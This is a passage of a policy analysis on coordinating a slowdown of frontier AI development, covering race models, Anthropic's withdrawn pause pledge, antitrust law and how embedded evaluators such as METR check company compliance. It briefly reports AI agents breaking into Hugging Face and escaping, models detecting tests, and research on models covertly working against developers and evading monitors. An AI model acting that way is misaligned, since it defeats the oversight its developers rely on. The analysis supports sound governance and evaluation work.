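Rewards and restrictions change the payoffs directly. In the example, a country always loses 3 by joining, so a members-only benefit worth more than 3 to each country would bring in all ten. A penalty of the same size on outsiders would do the same. The economist William Nordhaus suggested trade benefits for members of a climate club, and *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* proposes refunds that reward countries for joining, staying and complying.

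Such benefits often grow as more countries join the club. If membership were worth 0.5 for each other member, a country would gain from joining only once seven others had joined. After that, the rest would join without further persuasion, but the first seven would need some other reason.

The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Barrett credits this threat with deterring free riders. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* explains that the restrictions also stopped industries from moving to non-member countries and still selling to members. But the protocol was an easy case because substitutes for the harmful chemicals were available and, for most countries, the benefits of acting exceeded the costs.

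Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would export large quantities of the best chips only to states that international inspectors had found compliant. It would build on US export controls introduced in October 2022, which depend on the cooperation of Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea.

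A chip ban puts the most pressure on countries that cannot make their own chips, and few of those are close to leading in AI. It is also hard to threaten China with a restriction that the United States already imposes. Lifting that restriction in return for verified compliance might be a stronger incentive.

The remaining approach is to start with a few countries and add others later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting with the United States and China, which would both sit on an executive council. They would draw in other states by offering security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, then impose sanctions if necessary. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) expects members to press others to sign because the danger threatens everyone.

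*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that a laboratory first disclose its governance arrangements and later sign a contract giving an outsider the power to stop development. Disclosure is an easy first step because it requires neither revealing what the laboratory's models can do nor slowing down. For the same reason, it does little about the race, and its value depends on whether companies go on to sign the contract.

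### When would states accept a moratorium?

Edward Roussel and colleagues, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. A pause here delays the race without cancelling it, and one of the two still wins in the end. Four variables determine what they do:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the front-runner is ahead of the laggard.
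- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where losing a safe race is as good as winning it, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, is measured against the value of winning safely, which is 1. Both states bear it.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects doubt about whether and how superintelligence can be built. When σ is low, a small lead almost guarantees victory.

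A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses and wins has none. But racing improves a state's chance of winning against a rival that pauses.

The model has four possible outcomes. In "Preemption", both states race. In "Trust", each pauses if it expects the other to and races otherwise. In "Subversion", the front-runner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. In "Safe Harmony", both pause without needing reassurance.

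The formulas in the appendix show how bad a catastrophe must be for each outcome. The table uses *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, as in the paper's first chart. The front-runner in the right-hand column has a lead of 0.2, which gives it an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

| Outcome | Value of *C* if the states are level | Value of *C* if one is well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Both race** | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
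| **Each pauses if it trusts the other** | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| **Only the laggard races** | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| **Both pause** | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Two evenly matched states can therefore sustain a pause if they think losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Anyone who takes human extinction seriously would probably put this ratio, *C*, much higher. But when *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, a state that expects its rival to race will race too, so the pause depends on each state being confident that the other will pause.

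States move towards a pause if *C* rises or the winner's advantage falls. With *W* at 0.7, the threshold for a pause based on trust drops from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling σ to 0.2 has a similar effect.

Which side needs persuading depends on how the treaty affects the front-runner's lead. In this model, a joint pause preserves that lead, so the laggard is reluctant. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a treaty that treats both sides equally, which the leader may refuse. It finds that a state with an 80% chance of winning might still sign, and that the laggard could offer concessions if the leader would not.

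### Is 15% the right risk?

Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction are around 5%, while 38% to 51% of researchers see at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. In an older survey, the chances of bad and extremely bad outcomes added up to 31%. Given that range, 15% is reasonable, but the forecasts cover the effects of AI in general. The model's input should be the extra risk from racing instead of pausing, which nobody has measured.

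The same parameter also determines how much speed a state gains by racing, so a higher risk automatically makes a racing state faster. The table shows the thresholds for two evenly matched states, first with this link and then with the speed advantage held at its original value.

| Risk from racing | Pause possible with trust, *C* above | Both pause regardless, *C* above | With trust, speed fixed | Regardless, speed fixed |
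|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 2.9 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 32 |
| **15%** | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| **30%** | 0.6 | 21 | 0.3 | 3.1 |

In the original version, a more dangerous race makes states less willing to pause alone, because the rival gains more speed from being reckless, but if that gain is held fixed, more danger makes them more willing. The model is therefore unreliable for predicting when a state would pause without its rival. Its main claim is more robust, since even with a 5% risk and the speed gain fixed, two evenly matched states that trust each other can sustain a pause if they think a catastrophe is about seven times as bad as victory is good.

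Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see the danger, citing open letters, polls, the 2023 US executive order on AI safety and the new AI safety institutes. But President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. *C* is also a ratio, so it can fall if governments come to value winning more. The model leaves out other states and domestic politics, and the researchers expect more players to make a moratorium harder to sustain.

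### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic, without waiting for its rivals, promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The company dropped this pledge on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) points to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy acknowledges that this had not yet happened. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

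Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons in its announcement. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The US government had come to favour competitiveness over safety. And some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company acting alone. For example, the research organisation RAND thinks security against the most capable state hackers would probably require help from national security agencies.

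Critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that some now consider laboratories' safety commitments worthless, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. The criticism is strongest on timing, because a promise to stop matters most when a company has much to lose by stopping, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before having to act on it. Rivals can't rely on a promise that a company can rewrite on its own.

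The pledge had some influence, but rivals copied its general approach more readily than its binding promise to stop. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies on their promises to halt development if safeguards fell short, and none scored above 50% and eight scored 25% or less.

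Anthropic replaced the pledge partly with promises that depend on its competitors:

- If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, or until the lead is gone.
- If it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can make such a case, it will match their safety or delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

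Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors resembles the conditional promises described above, but if every developer waited for strong evidence that the others were already safe, none would have to act. A joint agreement could solve this by binding them all on the same day. One careless competitor is also enough to release Anthropic from its promise, and Anthropic decides for itself whether the conditions hold.

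Anthropic can still stop voluntarily, as Anthropic (2026) made explicit in an April revision. A laboratory can sometimes pause alone, as OpenAI did with parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Short pauses are manageable, but a company that pauses indefinitely could fall behind its rivals. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate that Anthropic signed computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, and commitments of that size are hard to reconcile with a long halt.

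In June 2026, Anthropic argued that a pause by one lab would mainly change which lab was ahead. Quartz reports that the company wanted several well-resourced labs, in several countries, to pause under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had done so.

### Rivals abroad and open-weight models

The most common objection to safety agreements is that the most important developers won't join. Axios reports that US laboratories and policymakers fear handing the lead to China, whose open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) are catching up.

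The objection is right that an agreement without these developers can only work for a limited time. Suppose the members are six months ahead and outsiders advance at the members' old speed. If the members stop completely, the outsiders catch up in six months. If the members continue at half speed, the outsiders take twelve months to catch up, during which the members make six months' worth of progress. Either way, the agreement delays the most advanced AI by six months, the length of the members' original lead.

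*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. If the leader stopped, the rival would need about a year to catch up, presumably because it is advancing more slowly. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that another country might catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, or in a couple of years if China paused too. Several months is long enough to test a model thoroughly or fix a known fault, but probably not to work out how to control superintelligence. Including China would allow a much longer pause than recruiting many smaller countries, provided that the United States and China could each respond in time if the other secretly broke the agreement.

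China has sent mixed signals, none of which shows whether it would accept a verified limit on its own developers. It signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation in July 2025. But it did not sign the Paris Call, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment.

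A limit that froze the current rankings would keep China behind, so China might ask for chips or access to foreign models in return for joining. The United States would resist terms that erased its lead, although Scher and colleagues accept that loss in their own proposal.

Open-weight models pose a different problem because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Each release also helps other outsiders, including those that could not have trained the model themselves. Gan finds that openness could in principle end the race, because if every laboratory published all its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, laboratories publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can use what they do publish. An open-weight release by a trailing developer shortens the leaders' head start, but the leaders still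 have a reason to stay ahead.

Members could agree in advance to relax their limits if a developer outside the agreement came within, say, two months of the frontier. This would make signing early less risky. But a member that wanted to race would have a reason to exaggerate how close outsiders were, so the agreement should have a non-competitor measure the gap.

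## When competition law stands in the way

An agreement that every leading company wants to join may still be illegal. Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, bars rivals from deciding together what to sell, at what price and when, and a joint slowdown is a decision about when to sell. The law restricts only agreements, so a company may still slow its own development or pledge to do so.

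A safety agreement, like a cartel, has terms, members, a way to detect cheating and a penalty for it. A cartel that restricts steel production needs detection and penalties because each member gains by secretly producing more. Inspections that reassure the parties to a safety agreement could therefore also help a prosecutor prove that the agreement existed.

American customers who win an antitrust case receive three times what they lost, and can collect the whole sum from any one of the companies involved. This liability can turn the assurance game described earlier back into a prisoner's dilemma. In the assurance game, two careful developers get 3 each, and one that rushes past a careful rival gets 2. If customers sue whenever both developers are careful, at an expected cost of 1.5 to each, mutual care is worth only 1.5, less than the 2 from rushing.

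Legal risk also weakens the penalties for breaking an agreement. Courts generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts, which undercuts Han and colleagues' suggestion that developers could enforce safety commitments through ordinary contracts. If the other developers instead jointly refused to share research with one that broke the agreement, it might sue them for an illegal boycott.

These difficulties arise mainly for agreements that companies make among themselves. Governments can agree on limits by treaty and then impose them by law.

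### The two American tests

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts read the section as forbidding only unreasonable restraints.

Courts condemn some agreements outright (*per se*), including deals between competitors to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. Once the plaintiff proves that such a deal existed, the defendants can't argue that the price was fair or that they meant well.

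Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, which works in steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or delaying better products.
2. The defendants show that it also helps competition, perhaps by creating a product that none of them could make alone.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would bring the same benefit. Otherwise the court weighs the harm against the benefit.

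A promise by all the leading companies to release no stronger model before March looks like a limit on output, so a court might condemn it outright. But judges are reluctant to condemn unfamiliar arrangements outright, and might apply the rule of reason instead. The companies could then argue that people buy more AI when they trust it. They could not simply argue that the agreement prevents disasters, because the Supreme Court rejected a very similar argument in 1978.

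### Why safety is not a defence

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* concerned a code of ethics that barred the society's members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competing on price would tempt engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. The argument for an AI safety agreement is much the same, that competition tempts developers to neglect safety.

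The Court ruled against the society without deciding whether the society was right about the danger. Under the rule of reason, judges consider an agreement's effect on competition, and they can't accept "a defense based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". Congress had chosen competition, so a trade that thought competition too dangerous had to ask Congress for an exception. In 1986 the Court ruled similarly against dentists who had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers and said they were protecting patients.

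This doesn't make every safety rule illegal. The Court accepted that professional rules can sometimes promote competition, and a shared safety test might do so by helping customers compare models whose safety they cannot judge for themselves. The argument is much weaker for a speed limit, which takes choices away from customers.

In 1969, the Department of Justice sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The carmakers settled and promised to stop. AI developers who agreed to slow down would be delaying a dangerous technology rather than a protective one, but like the carmakers, they would be rivals deciding together how fast a technology should advance.

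### The European rule

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements between companies that have the object or effect of restricting competition, including agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. This leniency gives each party to an illegal agreement a reason to report the others first.

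An agreement can be exempt from the ban if it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes no more restrictions than necessary, and leaves real competition in place. Safer products can count as a benefit, which may give AI developers more room to cooperate than they have in the United States. But the companies must prove that the agreement meets all four conditions, and a pause by every leading developer could easily fail the last one.

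### Which terms carry the most risk?

The ranking below is a rough judgement, since courts have yet to apply these tests to AI safety agreements.

| Term | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Sharing safety research** | Low | Each company can still build and sell what it likes |
| **Common testing standards** | Low to moderate | Leading companies could write tests that keep rivals out |
| **A shared trigger for pausing** | High | Companies agree in advance to withhold products |
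| **A cap on the rate of progress** | Highest | Companies agree not to compete on how good their products are |

A law that Congress passed in 1984 and later extended encourages joint research. Courts judge such research by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government in advance owe only actual damages if they lose a lawsuit, instead of three times as much. The danger is that companies will also share commercial information. Safety researchers may need to know that a rival's model can help design a pathogen, but they don't need to know its price or launch date. Keeping quiet about progress may also be safer, because Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing rivals' capabilities can make a race more dangerous.

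Standards are riskier because the companies that write them can use them to shut out competitors. In the 1980s, American makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used fire safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic at its annual meeting. In 1988, the Supreme Court upheld a judgment against one of the manufacturers. An AI testing standard would be easier to defend if smaller developers and customers could also vote on it, and if each company remained free to decide what to do about its score.

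*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives an early and detailed account of the shared trigger. In their scheme, developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work and notifies the others, which pause related work too. The developers resume work only after they have analysed the danger, taken precautions and met agreed safety thresholds.

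Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in who decides on the pause. They find the scheme promising but single out antitrust law as an obstacle. The tests above give roughly the following results for each version.

| Version | What makes developers pause | Position under competition law |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary** | Public pressure on each developer | Defensible if each really decides alone |
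| **Collective agreement** | A promise to one another | The most exposed version |
| **Shared auditor** | A promise to pause if any model fails the auditor's tests | Still an agreement, but an outsider applies it |
| **Legal duty** | A law that requires tests and pauses | Little to challenge, since no company needs to agree with another |

The hardest step to justify is the pause by all the other companies. If one company's model fails because its safeguards are poor, a plaintiff could argue that pausing only that model would be less restrictive. The companies would have to show that similar models probably share the fault. A pause would be easier to defend if it were short, covered one dangerous ability, and ended for each company as soon as an outside assessor approved its safeguards.

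An agreement to cap progress is harder to defend under competition law, because its purpose is to slow competition. That is why the slowdown proposals of 2026 came with a request for legal protection.

### The request for an exemption

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that it would help if the US government mediated talks between laboratories "or at least" enabled them. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that Amodei thought the government need not take part but would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman's reply that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption doesn't necessarily contradict this, because a company can admit outside evaluators on its own but needs other companies' agreement to set a common limit on the speed of development.

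The idea had reached Congress before the essay appeared. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. The companies' request seems to have been wider than Amodei's phrase suggests. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. A waiver for conversations would not necessarily protect the companies if they then slowed down together.

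"Moat-digging" means building barriers that keep new competitors out. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had made the same complaint on 15 September. The FTC enforces competition law alongside the Department of Justice. Ferguson said, in what he called a personal opinion, that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Regulation would make it harder for new companies to enter the market, and the exemption would let established ones stop competing with each other. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

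Some officials were less definite. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior American official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. The EU's antitrust chief saw competition itself as a protection against the risks of AI.

### Is it a cartel?

Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian competitor, accused the leading American AI laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to the leading companies writing them. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse", although they want safety talks and propose a structure for them.

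The charge has some merit, even though Cohere has an interest in making it. A joint slowdown would spare the leading developers some of the cost of outspending each other, and an equal limit on everyone would preserve the leaders' positions.

On the other side, a joint slowdown costs firms money in Fudenberg and Koh's model when the danger is low, so they would gain nothing by inventing a danger to justify one. Companies that are losing money on the race might still gain from doing so. Amodei also wants evaluators inside the companies, where they could notice the signs of a sham. The administration's objection that regulation would be a moat for the companies is hard to reconcile with Trump's statement that strongly enforced regulation would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

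The companies' motives matter less if the terms are useless to a cartel. An agreement could cover only the most capable models, so that smaller companies remained free to catch up. It could also ban any discussion of prices, customers or launch plans, require a government lawyer at every meeting, and expire after a year unless an outside body renewed it. But exempting less capable models would mean that the slowdown could last only until the smaller companies caught up.

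### The September lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in northern California. They pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok and want to represent all paying US subscribers. The plaintiffs are in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

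Huamani reports that the plaintiffs allege the companies made an illegal agreement largely in public, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. They say the agreement began with the July statement that senior employees of several laboratories signed. They claim that slower progress harms them by making a subscription worth less. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety.

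The plaintiffs first have to show an agreement. Since 2007, the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to allege facts that plausibly suggest one, and similar behaviour by rivals isn't enough. The public replies on 12 September are weak evidence of an agreement, because none of them set a speed, a date or a penalty, and Hassabis said the details needed work. The July statement is even weaker evidence, because it asked the government to act, and the law protects companies that lobby together.

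But an agreement need not be written or secret. In a 1939 case, a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight and asked each to impose the same restrictions on other cinemas. The distributors largely did so, and the Supreme Court found that they had conspired, because each knew that the plan needed the others. Amodei's essay was also a public invitation that needed several rivals to accept. The important difference is that the distributors carried out the plan. The plaintiffs would have a stronger case if the companies had slowed down together after 12 September.

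In its current policy, Anthropic promises to match the safety of careful competitors in some circumstances. If several companies published such promises and then slowed down at the same time, a court might treat even these pledges as evidence of an agreement. A developer can reduce this risk by tying its pledge to something other than its rivals' behaviour, such as a test result, but the pledge then reassures those rivals less.

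The plaintiffs must also prove a loss. They would have to estimate how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement, and how much of the delay came from each company's own decisions. OpenAI, for instance, paused some of its work after its agents escaped, a decision it could lawfully make alone.

The companies did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment. The court appears not to have ruled by early December, and the case may take years. In the meantime, it can discourage cooperation, since any email between laboratories about pacing could become evidence.

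### Ways to make an agreement lawful

The main remedies differ in who could still sue.

| Remedy | Who could still sue over conduct it covers |
|---|---|
| **Exemption by Congress** | Nobody under federal antitrust law |
| **Agency guidance or a review letter** | Customers, states and, in practice, a later administration |
| **Existing protection for research and standards** | Anyone, but often for actual damages only |
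| **Agreement under the Defense Production Act** | Nobody, if the companies keep to the approved plan |
| **Regulation** | Nobody, over what the law itself requires |

An exemption from antitrust law offers the most certainty, and is the remedy the Supreme Court pointed to in 1978. Congress has passed narrow exemptions before, including a 2015 law that protected companies exchanging information about cyber threats. The argument against an exemption is that it would outlast the emergency and protect conduct that nobody had foreseen. An agreement to cap the rate of progress probably needs an exemption, unless the government imposes the cap itself, but an agreement to share research doesn't.

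Guidance is quicker. A company can describe its plan to the Department of Justice and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the agencies aimed to answer urgent requests within a week. A letter would reassure companies about testing and incident reports, but it cannot stop subscribers from suing. Such guidance also depends on politics. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor as FTC chair, points out that Ferguson has said Trump alone decides what the agency does, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

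Most antitrust experts who answered a question on the subject in November preferred guidance to an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports their views. The Chamber, the country's largest business lobby, chose the experts and wrote the question, and it prints seven answers without names. One expert wanted the agencies to reply promptly, but warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another feared that if regulators could trade competition against safety, they would soon trade it against other political aims as well. Only one of the seven experts quoted was open to an exemption, and that expert would also have accepted guidance.

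These opinions are informed, but they are a poor measure of what antitrust lawyers think in general. They are also easy to read too much into, because an expert who says that existing law can handle "legitimate cooperation" has not said that a joint slowdown is legitimate.

In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. One established route is a standards body, which one of the Chamber's experts also recommended and which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning. A 2004 law spares such bodies from triple damages if they notify the government and follow fair procedures. However, it does not protect the companies that take part, which would remain exposed to antitrust claims if they used the body's standards to fix the pace of development.

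Holding talks at the government's invitation doesn't shield companies from antitrust liability. In 1940, the Supreme Court refused to excuse oil companies for fixing prices, although the companies said federal officials had known about and encouraged it. The White House ceremony in September therefore gave the signatories no immunity, but they have little need of it because their accord doesn't limit the pace of development.

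The Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, a term that also covers emergencies and critical infrastructure. Officials supervise the meetings, and companies that follow the approved plan have a defence against antitrust suits. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. Before approving an agreement, the attorney general must find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve its purpose. A pause after AI agents had attacked essential computer systems might qualify, but the administration, which dismisses the exemption request as an attempt to shut out competitors, would have to change its mind.

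Regulation removes the need for an agreement, because each company obeys the law. Khan wants Congress to legislate, as it did for railways, medicines and nuclear power. One of the Chamber's experts also thought rules set in advance were the best policy. Regulation would answer part of Cohere's complaint, since elected legislators would write the rules, though the leading companies would still lobby over them. Ferguson's worry about barriers to entry would remain, so such a law should probably exempt small developers.

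Legislation is slow, so Bores and colleagues asked the companies to negotiate a pacing framework without waiting for it. But a request from individual legislators does not protect the companies from antitrust law. A state can shield private conduct from federal antitrust law only if it clearly adopts the restriction as its own policy and actively supervises it, which would require legislation.

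## Checking compliance inside companies

Most of an AI company's work happens on its own computers, so rivals checking whether it is keeping an agreement have to rely on what the company publishes or on outsiders it lets in. How much either reveals depends on what the company promised.

A company might promise, "We will not use a model internally until our safety team has reviewed it." OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, which requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff. The company broke its promise if anyone used the model for work before the date the safety team approved it, so checking compliance requires records of both dates.

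Six routes could bring such facts to light.

| Route | What the checker sees | What stays hidden | Promises it can confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Published reports** | What the company chooses to describe | The records behind the description | To publish something by a deadline |
| **Outside tests of a model** | How the model behaves | How the company made and used it | That a released model refuses certain requests |
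| **Audits of procedures** | Written rules and a sample of records | Models missing from the auditor's list | To set up a review team and follow its rules |
| **Embedded evaluators** | Records, systems and staff, within agreed limits | Anything outside those limits | To review every model before using it |
| **Incident reports** | Events that went wrong | Breaches that caused no trouble | None, but they can expose a breach |
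| **Whistleblowers** | What certain employees know | What nobody dares to report | None, but they can expose a breach |

### Working the promise through the routes

An accurate public report can still give readers the wrong impression. In August 2026, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, though by less than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company put its central estimate just below 2 in an unpublished version and considered a higher figure plausible. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. A company could likewise write that it reviews every model before use, without mentioning that it doesn't count experimental versions as models.

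Testing a released model cannot show whether its developer kept a promise to review it before staff used it. Suppose two companies have identical models, but one reviewed its model before staff used it and the other did so only after a month of use. Both models would give the same answers to every test, so the results should not change anyone's confidence that either company kept its promise. Testing early versions, as OpenAI has let outside groups do since GPT-4, doesn't solve this, because those versions also contain no record of who has used them.

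Some models are never released, including one that helped break into Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the break-in, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, and that models can sometimes detect tests.

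An auditor of procedures could ask for the approval forms and usage records of a sample of models. Suppose a company used ten of its 200 model versions before review. An auditor who picks 20 versions at random has a 66% chance of finding at least one breach. If the company used only one version before review, the chance is 10%. If the company picks the 20, or leaves the offending versions off the list, the chance could be zero.

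Embedded evaluators can do better because they work inside the company. They could compare the list of reviewed models with the logs of every model running on the company's computers, which would expose late reviews and models missing from the list. But they may not get to see those logs. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, the private evidence consisted of existing internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. People can give false answers in interviews or in writing, but to hide a breach from someone reading its logs, a company would have to alter the logs.

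Incident reports help reveal a breach only if it leads to a serious incident. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Using a model a week earlier than an agreement allows does not count as an incident under the law unless something goes badly wrong. The law also exempts the reports from public-records requests, so a rival might never see them.

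Employees are the people most likely to know about a hidden breach. OpenAI has run an anonymous line for reporting concerns since 2024, and its policy allows staff to go to government agencies. Anthropic has a policy for reports that it has broken its own safety policy, but when AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, surveyed the field, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their whistleblowing policies. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. A breach of an agreement between companies might be neither. However, the law also requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so the parties could extend this protection by writing the agreement's commitments into those frameworks.

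### METR at Anthropic

ABC News reported that the embedded evaluators in Amodei's September proposal would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

A month later, on 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give METR staff this kind of access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR employees have this access and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. However, Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive details, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The company also uses SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, but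 gives evaluators other than METR less access and narrower rights to publish.

METR's first results from inside Anthropic came out on 5 November. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff had worked there from 12 August to 29 October, starting a month before Amodei's pledge. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

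Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the removal and to explain which conclusions depended on the missing material. The report included a table of important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, and its main conclusions about risk appeared in full.

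The access still produced findings that outsiders could not have reached on their own. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If an agreement required extra safeguards above such a threshold, an outside judgement like this could keep the company from deciding alone when the requirement took effect.

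Both METR documents concern how fast AI is accelerating research and how dangerous that is, so neither is a check on whether Anthropic kept the example promise to review each model before using it.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 22 September, OpenAI set out how it would keep Altman's promise to admit embedded evaluators too. Its plans rely on the safety case, a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that assessors would examine whether the evidence supports the argument and whether staff followed the safety case's conditions, including those on internal use. These checks would cover the promise in the worked example if a safety case required a review before use.

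The first assessments are narrower. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company named four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the tasks it gave them:

- Apollo Research will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI also intends to have METR test its monitoring.
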